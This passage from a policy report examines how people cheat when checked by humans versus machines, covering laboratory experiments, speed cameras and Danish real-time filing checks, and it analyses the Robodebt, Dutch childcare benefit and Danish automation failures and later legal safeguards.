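Anyone interested only in the average prize should therefore have reported a 6. Protte and Djawadi varied whether an experimenter drawing numbered balls or a computer program ran the lotteries, and whether students knew the rules. Students who did not know the rules were told only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the prize.

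| | Person, known rules | Machine, known rules | Person, secret rules | Machine, secret rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 48 | 41 | 43 | 38 |
| Told the truth | 52% | 51% | 61% | 42% |
| Exaggerated a little | 35% | 39% | 19% | 11% |
| Reported a 6 | 13% | 10% | 21% | 47% |
| Average exaggeration among cheats | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

When students knew the rules, the size of their lies differed by only 0.12 standard deviations between a person and a machine applying them, which could easily be chance. When the rules were secret, students who cheated told bigger lies to the machine than to the person, by 0.75 standard deviations. Small lies almost vanished, and most students either told the truth or claimed the maximum.

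Hiding the rules had a larger effect than using a machine. Among students who cheated when a machine checked them, it increased the size of the lie by 1.5 standard deviations. Protte and Djawadi suggest that people who know the odds weigh the risk of each lie, and many settle for a small one. When people don't know the odds, a small lie seems no safer than a large one, so those who cheat may as well claim the maximum.

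The result for secret rules is less certain than the one for known rules. It compares only 17 cheats who faced a person with 22 who faced a machine, and the difference was only just statistically significant. The difference in the share of students who cheated at all, 40 against 58 per cent, was not significant. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance and examined several measures of cheating. But the pattern holds when honest students are included. On average, students exaggerated by 2.2 when a machine applied secret rules and by 1.1 or 1.2 in each of the other groups.

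Tax agencies keep their methods for choosing audits secret to stop people from working around them, as Belgium does with its enforcement threshold. The Paderborn results suggest that this secrecy may lead to more cheating when software does the choosing. They do not show that an agency should publish everything, because about half the students cheated even when they knew the rules. An agency could explain what kinds of figures its software compares without revealing the score that triggers an audit, but the experiment tested only full disclosure and almost no disclosure.

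### Evading tax against a computer inspector

*Evading the algorithm* (Mutzner, Oberhauser and colleagues, 2023) used a game that is more like taxation. Its 300 online participants played taxpayers for three blocks of 15 rounds. In each round, they chose whether to underreport their taxes while an inspector chose whether to inspect. Participants who underreported gained five tokens if the inspector did not inspect and lost ten if the inspector did. Honest reporting left their tokens unchanged.

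Participants faced a different inspector in each block, in random order. The instructions described the inspector as another person, a simple algorithm or a complex artificial intelligence that mimics human decisions. In fact, all three followed the same prepared sequences of inspections, so any difference in behaviour came from what participants believed about the inspector.

| Share of rounds in which participants evaded | Person | Simple algorithm | Complex AI |
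|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–15 | 34% | 44% | 46% |
| Rounds 16–30 | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Rounds 31–45 | 28% | 34% | 28% |

The first block gives the cleanest comparison, because participants did not yet know that there were other kinds of inspector. Those who faced a machine evaded about ten percentage points more often than those who thought they faced a person. Calling the machine a complex AI did not reduce evasion in this block. Participants evaded less against the complex AI than against the simple algorithm only in later blocks, after they had met another kind of inspector. By the last block, they evaded at almost the same rate against the complex AI as against a person. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that participants thought a more capable system was more likely to catch them, or that they applied habits from dealing with people.

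Evasion was a bad bet against any of these inspectors. If c is the chance of an inspection, the average gain from evading is

5(1 − c) − 10c = 5 − 15c,

which is positive only when c is below one-third. The prepared sequences inspected in 40 to 60 per cent of rounds, so evading lost between one and four tokens a round on average. Participants saw the result of each round, and evasion fell from block to block, which is what one would expect if they were learning. The extra evasion against machines cost the evaders money, so it is hard to explain as a shrewd judgement that machines are easier to fool.

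The participants' opinions did not match their behaviour. Neither their attitude to taxes nor their comfort with technology predicted how much they evaded. Afterwards they rated the computer as more objective and slightly fairer than a human inspector, but they still preferred to play against a person. Similarly, people in the Flemish survey expected AI to be less biased but did not think the whole procedure was fairer.

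Murakami and Taguchi found a much smaller difference in a study published by Doshisha University in Japan. Of their 116 student participants, 78 played taxpayers, who declared an income in each of 20 rounds, and 38 played auditors. Taxpayers who faced a student auditor declared 78.1 per cent of their income, and those who faced a computer declared 76.1 per cent. The gap was statistically significant in a regression that allowed for differences between participants. Men complied less with the computer than with a person, while women complied more.

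Taxpayers could predict the computer better than the student auditors, so the two conditions differed in more than who did the auditing. Everyone received a list of recommended audit probabilities for each level of declared income, which the computer always followed but the students could ignore. In the model behind the game, the auditor also gains when the taxpayer pays more. Honest taxpayers may therefore have been sparing a fellow student a loss, a motive that would not apply to a salaried tax inspector.

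The gap in cheating between human and machine checks seems to depend on what participants know about the checks. It was threefold when nobody could detect a lie, about ten points when participants had to guess the inspection rate, and two points or none when they knew the odds. The experiments differ in too many ways to prove this, but the pattern fits the idea that shame matters most when people have little else to base their decision on.

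### What students and small stakes can show

Because researchers assigned participants to a person or a machine at random, these experiments can show that the label on the checker changes behaviour. They are much weaker evidence of how much it would change taxpayers' behaviour. Participants in the online game earned an average bonus of £2.56, and nearly three-quarters of them were under 30. In Paderborn, one student in each session could win up to €90, and even a penalised cheat went home with money. A taxpayer who hides income, by contrast, could owe more in penalties than he gained.

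The amount of cheating also depends on who takes part. In Paderborn, 64 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women overstated their number, and people who were more willing to take risks cheated more. Middle-aged business owners might behave differently from students. Lying to an experimenter about a card also harms no public service and carries no risk of an audit.

The laboratory contrast may also be too sharp, because taxpayers rarely choose between a person and a machine. A Swedish nurse who approves her return on her phone sees no one, whether an official or a program later checks her commuting claim. Risk-scoring software usually picks the return and a human auditor examines it, so an evader still has to explain himself to a person. If shame before another person keeps people from cheating, it may continue to do so when much of the process is automated, as long as they know a person will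 eventually be involved.

### A different checker or a better chance of being caught?

Automation usually replaces a person with a machine and also makes checks far more common, because a program can check every return while officials can audit only a few. Experiments such as the one in Paderborn hold the chance of a penalty constant, so they measure only the effect of replacing the person.

The Belgian researchers' model of compliance can separate the effect of shame from the effect of the chance of being caught. In that model, a person pays if the tax (t) plus the trouble of complying (c) is no more than the expected cost of being caught (d) plus the discomfort of not doing one's duty (m). Suppose t is 0.30, c is 0.05, d is 0.28 and m is 0.08, and half of m is the wish not to look dishonest to an official. The person pays, because t + c is 0.35 and d + m is 0.36. If a machine takes over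 with the same chance of catching evaders, m falls to 0.04 and d + m to 0.32, so the person evades. But if the machine checks everyone, d might rise to 0.45. Then d + m is 0.49, and the person pays even without the shame.

The Paderborn payoffs give a similar result. A student who drew a 2 and claimed a 6 gained €30 on average, because the chance of a penalty was only 40 per cent. If the machine had checked every card and penalised every lie, the same claim would have lost €15, and no plausible difference in embarrassment would have made it attractive.

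Field studies can rarely separate the effect of being checked by software from the effect of being checked more often. That would require officials to check some people as often as software checks others, and officials are too few and too expensive to do so. The studies below therefore mainly show the effect of near-certain checking.

### Speed cameras near Prague

Libor Dušek and Christian Traxler (2022), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, studied automatic speed cameras in a suburb of Prague. The cameras recorded the driving histories of more than a million cars over several years, including every trip within the speed limit, so the researchers could see what drivers did next whether or not they received a ticket.

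The researchers compared drivers just above the speed that triggered a ticket with drivers just below it, who were almost identical except for the ticket. They also followed the same cars before and after a ticket arrived, and found similar results. After a ticket, drivers exceeded the limit about a third less often and committed offences serious enough for another ticket about 70 per cent less often. They slowed down immediately and had not returned to their old habits two years later. Higher fines seemed to add a little to the effect, but the estimate was imprecise.

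The cameras had measured these drivers all along, and the drivers learned from the ticket that someone acted on the measurements. This may explain why the effect lasted, while the effect of the drunk-driving crackdown Tyler described did not. Drivers who kept passing the cameras had no reason to think that few offenders get caught.

The study does not show whether a police officer would have influenced drivers more than a letter. An officer who stopped every speeding car might embarrass drivers more, but no town could afford to have one on every road at all hours. Fixed cameras also cover only the roads where they are installed, much as an agency's automatic checks cover only the income it has data on.

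### Checks that run while people file

Denmark uses similar checks to verify what taxpayers enter in their returns while they are still filing. Hedeager and Skov (2021) studied this system in *Using real-time verification of self-reported information to reduce tax evasion*. The Rockwool Foundation, a Danish research institution that published the study, sums up the result as less tax cheating with a new control system.

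Danish officials have been especially interested in deductions that no employer or bank reports. Kreiner (2020), in *Lessons about tax evasion and tax avoidance*, describes a module that the tax agency added to its online filing system in 2013 to reduce false deductions for child support and alimony. He calls it "semi third-party reporting", because it falls between a bank's report and a taxpayer's unsupported claim, and concludes that such tools may further improve compliance. A father who is tempted to claim more than he paid encounters the module before he files a false return, so nobody has to accuse him of anything, and he can correct a genuine mistake without a penalty.

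The Danish administration uses many such tools, which it calls digital "stopklodser" (stop blocks). *Effekten af digitale stopklodser i skattekontrollen* (2025), an official report to the Danish parliament's tax committee, sorts them into four types.

| Type | What it does | Example or result |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted display | Hides boxes that probably do not apply | Between 75 and 99% of the boxes on a company's return start out hidden |
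| Locked and pre-filled boxes | Enters figures from employers, banks and others | About 98% of ordinary employees' income arrives this way |
| Automatic rejection | Refuses an entry that fails a check | The taxpayer must correct it |
| Referral to an official | Holds a doubtful entry for a person to examine | Accounts for about half the measured revenue |

The report estimates that 11 of these tools bring in over 3 billion kroner a year. For the nine with cost figures, the extra revenue was about four to 16 times the cost, a return at least as good as that of ordinary audits in the same areas. One of the smallest tools hides a payroll-tax deduction from about 20,000 firms without employees. It raises 400,000 to 900,000 kroner a year and cost roughly 100,000.

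These figures do not measure how honest people are, because hiding a box prevents its misuse whatever a firm's owner thinks of the state, and the tools stop innocent mistakes as well as fraud. The 3 billion also overlaps with the results of ordinary audits, because officials follow up the referred cases. The report could not estimate the tools' combined effect or determine whether the gains outweigh any extra trouble for taxpayers. A firm entitled to a hidden deduction has to contact the agency to claim it, and some firms may not know they can.

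Automatic reporting can also benefit taxpayers. In 2008 Danish charities began reporting donations to the tax agency, which entered the deductions on people's returns. Kreiner reports that the number of people receiving the deduction rose by about 150,000. The number should have fallen if exaggerated claims had been the main problem before, so many honest donors had evidently not been claiming what they were owed.

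Even a very small charge can change behaviour if it is certain. Until 2010, Danes who owed tax at the end of the year paid no interest if they settled before 1 July, and most of the money arrived close to that deadline. After a reform, they owed interest at 4.6 per cent from 1 January. According to Kreiner, people paid about 60 days sooner. On a debt of 5,000 kroner, 60 days of interest comes to only about 38 kroner, but people owed it whether or not they were audited.

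A tax agency's data is not enough to ensure compliance if taxpayers never encounter a check. Copenhagen's Airbnb hosts failed to report more than 176 million kroner of income in 2018, according to the ROCKWOOL Foundation's *Most Copenhagen Airbnb hosts did not report their income to tax authorities*. A 2019 agreement to share Airbnb's data with the government did not stop the underreporting. Swedish banks' reports likewise had only a small effect on the wealth tax until the agency put the figures on the return. A host who sees an empty box on his return may not know that the agency has his figures, or may doubt that anyone will compare them with what he reports.

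## What happens to trust and compliance when an automated system is wrong?

Automated checks that cover everyone can also make the same mistake about everyone. In Australia, the Netherlands and Denmark, automated benefit and tax systems went wrong for years before anyone stopped them. Official inquiries have established what failed in each country, but governments measured the effects on trust and compliance much less carefully.

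### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover benefit overpayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. A program took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the program treated the difference as hidden income. Anyone who could not prove otherwise received a demand for repayment.

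Suppose a gardener earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she receives a benefit of 500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above 100 that she earns in a fortnight. She truthfully reports no earnings while she is out of work. The program sees an annual income of 26,000 and assumes that she earned

26,000 / 26 = 1,000

in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. On that assumption, each benefit payment was too high by

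0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 450,

and over 13 fortnights she owes 5,850. Her true debt is zero.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and few people on unemployment benefits do. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the royal commission on the scheme, points out on Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students especially badly, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

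The gardener could clear herself only by showing when she had worked. The scheme covered benefits going back to the 2010–11 tax year, so she might have needed payslips that were five years old. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. The new scheme made averaging routine and left recipients to disprove the result. Some could not reply because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

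The department raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in false debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. *Accountability and justice*, a report calling for a royal commission, reports that the government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million in repayments.

Several warnings failed to stop the scheme. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law, but the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging. After heavy public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was lawful, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were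 preparing the proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

Members of the appeals tribunal also rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the department kept using it. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the method broke the law. The Federal Court also found averaging unlawful that year, SBS News reports. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, over four years after the scheme began, and reduced all the affected debts to zero in 2020.

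In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the royal commission's 2023 verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is well above the value of the false debts.

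### The Dutch rule of full repayment

The Dutch tax office used to run the childcare benefit, which refunds part of what parents pay for childcare. Software scored applications for risk to help officials decide whom to check. Having two nationalities could make a parent look suspicious, according to a summary by NL Times (2020) of the first parliamentary inquiry. But the checks would have done limited damage if the penalty for a mistake had been proportionate.

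Suppose a mother's childcare costs 12,000 euros a year, of which the state pays 10,000 and she should pay 2,000, but she pays only 1,900. A proportionate rule might take back a twentieth of the benefit, or 500 euros. The tax office would have taken back all 10,000. If she had made the same mistake for three years, she would have owed 30,000 euros for underpaying by 300.

Even a fairly accurate risk score would send many honest parents into such a system. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 claimants are committing fraud, and the software flags 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. It flags 1,600 fraudsters and 4,900 honest people, so about three in four of the people flagged are honest. That may be acceptable if officials only ask to see some invoices, but it is much more dangerous if any gap in the paperwork can force a family to repay all the benefits it has received.

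Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud and had to repay thousands of euros. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) dates these practices from 2004 to 2019. Parents had to prove they had paid everything, often without knowing what the tax office thought was wrong, because it gave no reasons. One couple had to repay 1,500 euros a month, more than the mother earned. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that fines raised the couple's debt from 30,000 to 170,000 euros and that the authorities took their two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though that figure doesn't show how many would have stayed at home without the scandal.

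For years, the courts upheld full repayment. The practice ended after the highest administrative court changed its interpretation of the law in October 2019. By then, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament had exposed it. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### Denmark: debts and house prices

Danes trust their tax administration more than most people trust theirs, but its systems have failed too. In 2005 the state took over from local councils the job of collecting public debts, and planned a single system, called EFI, to do much of the work automatically. EFI started in 2013, years late. In September 2015 the tax minister shut it down after lawyers found that it had collected some debts unlawfully, including some that were too old to enforce.

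Debtors had little chance of catching such errors because they would have had to know when each debt expired. The errors did more harm to the state. Officials could not easily tell which claims were still valid, so they stopped most automatic collection, and the money owed to public bodies later passed 100 billion kroner.

Property valuations, which determine housing taxes, failed more slowly. In 2013 the national audit office criticised their accuracy, and the government stopped revaluing homes and kept using its 2011 figures. Its new computer models took much longer than planned, and homeowners did not start receiving new valuations until 2021. In September 2023 the valuation agency published preliminary figures for about 1.7 million homes, some of them plainly wrong. A new property tax used these figures from January 2024, with a promise to correct bills later. Owners could not appeal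 until they received a final valuation.

Trust in the administration evidently did not prevent these failures. It may have made the public more patient, but the errors also did less harm than those in Australia and the Netherlands. Homeowners with absurd valuations could expect a correction, and they were not accused of fraud.

### Faults in the law, the software and the appeals

A system can go wrong because the law is bad, because the software or its data does not carry out the law, or because people cannot get mistakes corrected.

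| System | Law | Software and data | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Required income for each fortnight | Replaced it with a yearly average | Recipients had to disprove the debt, and rulings for one person did not help others |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Courts and officials read it as requiring full repayment | Risk scoring singled out some groups | Parents received no reasons, and courts upheld the rule until 2019 |
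| Danish debt collection | Many kinds of debt with different rules | Lost track of which debts were valid | Debtors had to notice that a debt had expired |
| Danish valuations | Taxes depended on figures the state could not produce in time | Some values were plainly wrong | No appeal against preliminary figures |

Better software would have ended Robodebt, because social security law already required the right calculation, but in the Netherlands even perfect software would have kept demanding full repayment from a mother who was 100 euros short. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the summary of a second inquiry, blames parliament for passing flawed laws, officials for acting unlawfully, and judges for failing to protect people even though they knew how harsh the results were. The inquiry also found that agencies had a financial reason to look for fraud,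 because they counted on recovered benefits to help fund their budgets.

Appeals could have limited the damage in both countries. The Australian tribunal repeatedly reached the right answer, but one person's successful appeal did not change the program that was producing the debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish more of its first decisions on social security, so that people could see when others had won on the same point.

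### Can consistency earn legitimacy if the rule is wrong?

Robodebt applied the same averaging formula to every recipient, the Dutch tax office demanded full repayment for small and large mistakes alike, and Denmark used shared models to value homes. These systems were unpopular, which suggests that treating everyone by the same rule is not enough to earn legitimacy.

Arguably, the systems were inconsistent because they ignored differences that mattered. Averaging income treated a gardener who had worked only part of the year like someone who had worked all year and lied about it. A mother who was 100 euros short had to repay the full amount, just like a parent who had invented a child. Officials also applied the rules unevenly. The Dutch authorities checked some groups more than others, and Australian officials were inconsistent about protecting vulnerable people from the scheme.

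This reply saves the principle but makes it less useful. Any rule treats some differences as irrelevant, and a government can always claim that it has chosen the right ones. Public acceptance then depends on whether people think the rule makes sensible distinctions, as it did with the British poll tax. Consistency can make a rule that people accept more legitimate, but it seems to do little for one they think is unjust. It may even make matters worse, because lenient officials can no longer make exceptions.

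A fault in a program recurs in every similar case. A program that misread "lives with", for example, would make the same mistake for every family affected. But a uniform error is also easier to undo once someone admits it. Australia could cancel every debt that used averaging because all of them had the same flaw. Dutch officials had to work out family by family who had suffered an injustice, which critics say has been slow. It may also have been inaccurate. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), citing seven people involved and internal documents, reports that at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims received 30,000 euros or more each. That would total at least 600 million euros, and it could create a new grievance among people who repaid a genuine debt and received nothing.

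### What Dutch surveys show

The Netherlands has the best data on attitudes before and after a failure, because its tax agency, the Belastingdienst, has run a yearly survey since 1994. The agency's *Resultaten Fiscale Monitor 2022* found that tax morale was unchanged among citizens, businesses of all sizes and tax advisers. A government letter published by the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2025), reported that tax morale was stable and high in 2024 and that the great majority of people and businesses thought it important to follow the tax rules.

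These results make a collapse in Dutch tax morale unlikely, but the surveys could easily miss a large effect on the victims. If 30,000 of 10 million taxpayers were victims, a survey of 2,000 people would include about six. Even if all six dropped from 4 to 1 on a five-point scale, the average would fall by 0.009 points, which is too little for a survey of that size to detect. The surveys measure whether news of the scandal changed everyone else's attitudes, and it apparently did not. The Panama leak similarly did not change Swedes' willingness to hide income.

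Tax morale is also different from trust. The Belastingdienst was worried enough about trust to ask Utrecht University for advice in late 2023. For the university's *Vertrekken vanuit vertrouwen*, researchers interviewed 18 tax officials and 19 citizens and reanalysed the survey data. They argue that trust grows out of dealings between citizens and the agency, and depends on both sides acting honestly. This fits the Swedish finding that people judge the tax agency mainly by their own experience. The study does not measure how much trust the scandal destroyed.

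Dienst Toeslagen, the agency that now pays benefits, also surveys the people who receive them. In its *Fiscale monitor 2024* (2024), recipients rated its service between neutral and positive on average, and far fewer needed help with applications than in 2019. The agency changed its questions on service in 2024, so the ratings cannot be compared with earlier ones. The survey covers only recipients, so it also leaves out anyone who was too frightened to claim again.

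### Did people claim less or cheat more?

Some people seem to avoid claiming benefits. In interviews by the Dutch financial education programme Wijzer in geldzaken (2022), fear of having to repay was one of the main reasons for not applying. Some people had had to repay benefits themselves, and others knew someone who had. Most found applying easy but had trouble later, when they had to report every change in their income.

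National figures don't show a general retreat from benefits. In *Onbenut recht*, a study for the Dutch government's economic research institute, Verberk, Hofland and Presse (2025) found that the share of entitled people who did not claim rose for some benefits between 2018 and 2021 but fell for the child budget, a payment to parents. If the scandal had frightened parents in general, the effect should have shown up in claims for the child budget. Official estimates put the share who don't claim the childcare benefit at only 3.4 per cent, compared with 11 or 12 per cent for help with rent and health insurance. Many working parents can't afford childcare without the benefit, though, so they may claim it even if they distrust the agency.

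A person who stops claiming benefits breaks no law, so this would not show up in any measure of compliance. It still matters for people's willingness to deal honestly with the state. *Accountability and justice* says that Robodebt made many people less willing to engage with government services and to trust them, but it gives no figure.

There are good reasons to expect a system like Robodebt to damage compliance. Let p be the chance that a cheat has to pay a penalty F, and q the chance that an honest person has to pay the same amount by mistake. The cheat expects to lose pF and the honest person qF, so the threat gives people a reason to be honest worth only

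(p − q)F.

If the penalty is 1,000 and an agency penalises 80 per cent of cheats and 2 per cent of honest people, honesty saves a person 780 on average. If the agency penalises 70 per cent of honest people, honesty saves only 100, even though the agency catches as many cheats as before. An honest gardener with irregular work and no old payslips was almost certain to be penalised, so she had little financial reason to report accurately next time, though it was still the right thing to do.

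In the British laboratory experiment on mistaken audits, taxpayers complied less in the round after an overestimate. But the effect of Robodebt and the Dutch scandal on their victims' compliance is unknown, because nobody appears to have published a study that follows the victims through their later tax returns or benefit reports. Such a study would be feasible, since both governments know whom they wrongly pursued and could compare them with similar people they did not pursue.

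The Danish evidence is also inconclusive. Debts owed to public authorities grew after EFI closed, but this may be because the state stopped collecting them, not because people became less willing to pay. Random audits of Danish businesses show no sign of a lasting decline in honesty, but the earliest results are for 2017, after EFI had failed, so they can't be compared with a baseline from before the failure.

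### Legal protections in late 2026

Governments have since adopted or proposed several protections, and many of them are not yet law.

| Protection | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: privacy notice | Privacy policies must mention significant automated decisions | Applies from 10 December 2026 |
| Australia: legal authority | Software needs express authority in law to make administrative decisions | Official guidance for drafting new laws |
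| Australia: general framework | One set of rules for all agencies | Under development |
| Australia: independent MP's bill | Risk assessments, explanations, human override and a public register | Before parliament |
| Netherlands: hardship clause | Officials can reduce disproportionate repayments | In force since 2020 |
| Netherlands: algorithm register | Agencies publish descriptions of their algorithms | Online since 2022, started without a legal duty to use it |
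| EU: data protection law | Limits on decisions made by software alone | In force since 2018, with exceptions |
| EU: AI Act | Stricter rules and a right to an explanation for high-risk AI | Adopted in 2024, applying in stages |

The royal commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under it, agencies would tell people in plain language that they use automated decisions, give them a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to audit the systems. More than three years later, Australia still has no general framework. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024) counted 46 provisions in Acts that authorise automated decisions, with varying safeguards. In August 2025 the department was still considering a framework,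 according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), and in July 2026 iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead the work.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials that software needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision. This requirement would not have stopped Robodebt, because Australian social security law had allowed computers to make decisions since 2001. The law let the department automate decisions but did not let it calculate income the way Robodebt did.

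The new privacy rule is fairly broad. The consultant Mark Neely (2026) explains in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that it covers programs that make a decision or substantially help to make one, even when a person reviews the output. But the notice goes into a privacy policy, which few people read, and the gardener would not learn from it that a program calculated her particular debt.

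A bill from the independent MP Kate Chaney would go much further. It would generally ban software from making discretionary judgements and let the Ombudsman audit systems, according to OPAX's tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The page records no progress since Chaney introduced the bill on 7 September 2026, and bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. In her announcement, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Chaney complained that an algorithm had recently decided older people's care funding for most of a year, with no official able to override it. After pressure from the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only of "clearly incorrect" results.

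The Dutch reforms come closer to addressing the cause of the harm. Besides the hardship clause, the government has been preparing to pay childcare providers directly, so that parents would have nothing to repay. In 2020, a Dutch court also struck down SyRI, a separate system for scoring people's risk of benefit fraud, because it violated the right to private life. But the parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that the patterns behind the scandal remained and that it "could happen again tomorrow". The inquiry called for a right to personal contact with officials, easier access to legal aid and the abolition of the benefits system.

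EU law would cover these cases unevenly. The data protection rules mainly restrict decisions that software makes alone, so an agency can often avoid them by having an official make the final decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed this gap by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The AI Act treats AI that grants, reduces or reclaims public benefits as high-risk. But under the Act, AI used by tax and customs authorities in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk, as Owens, Stern and colleagues point out in *AI Governance and Taxpayers' Rights in a Digital Age*. A tool for choosing tax audits could therefore escape requirements that apply to a similar tool for benefits. The Act would probably not cover simple arithmetic like Robodebt's, since it is not meant for programs that only carry out rules written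 by people.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. An updated Council of Europe convention would let people have their views considered before software alone makes a significant decision about them, but by April 2025 only 28 of the organisation's 46 members had ratified it. Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne (2025), in *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration*, conclude that existing European law does not adequately control the risks when tax authorities use AI. They stress the harm from false positives, because a wrong accusation by an agency that can seize money does more damage than a false alarm from a cancer test, which further tests can correct.

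### Is there evidence that the protections work?

Survey experiments suggest that people think automated decisions are fairer when they come with specific reasons or proper human review. There is much less evidence that legal duties to provide these things prevent errors or restore trust after one.

Freedom of information law requires Australian agencies to publish how they make decisions that affect the public. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Its report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, found that only four disclosed that they used automation, and none of the 23 had published a policy on it. Some of the other 19 may not use automation, but outside sources suggested that at least two did. The review shows that people can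 remain uninformed despite a general duty to publish, though it did not measure whether disclosure increases trust in an agency.

Access to evidence may help people more than a notice does. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies disputes over benefits algorithms by how much evidence the challengers could obtain. Challengers with full access won some remedy, including people who contested cuts to care in Idaho and Arkansas and false fraud accusations in Michigan. Those who challenged Indiana's automated welfare system had no access and lost. But California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits even though the challengers had no access. The pattern also doesn't prove that access caused the successes, because courts and inquiries may demand more evidence when a case already looks strong. Robodebt counts as a case of full access, but the royal commission published its findings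 more than three years after the scheme had stopped. The Ombudsman had investigated early enough to help but received misleading information. The royal commission therefore recommended a legal duty for departments to assist the Ombudsman, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.
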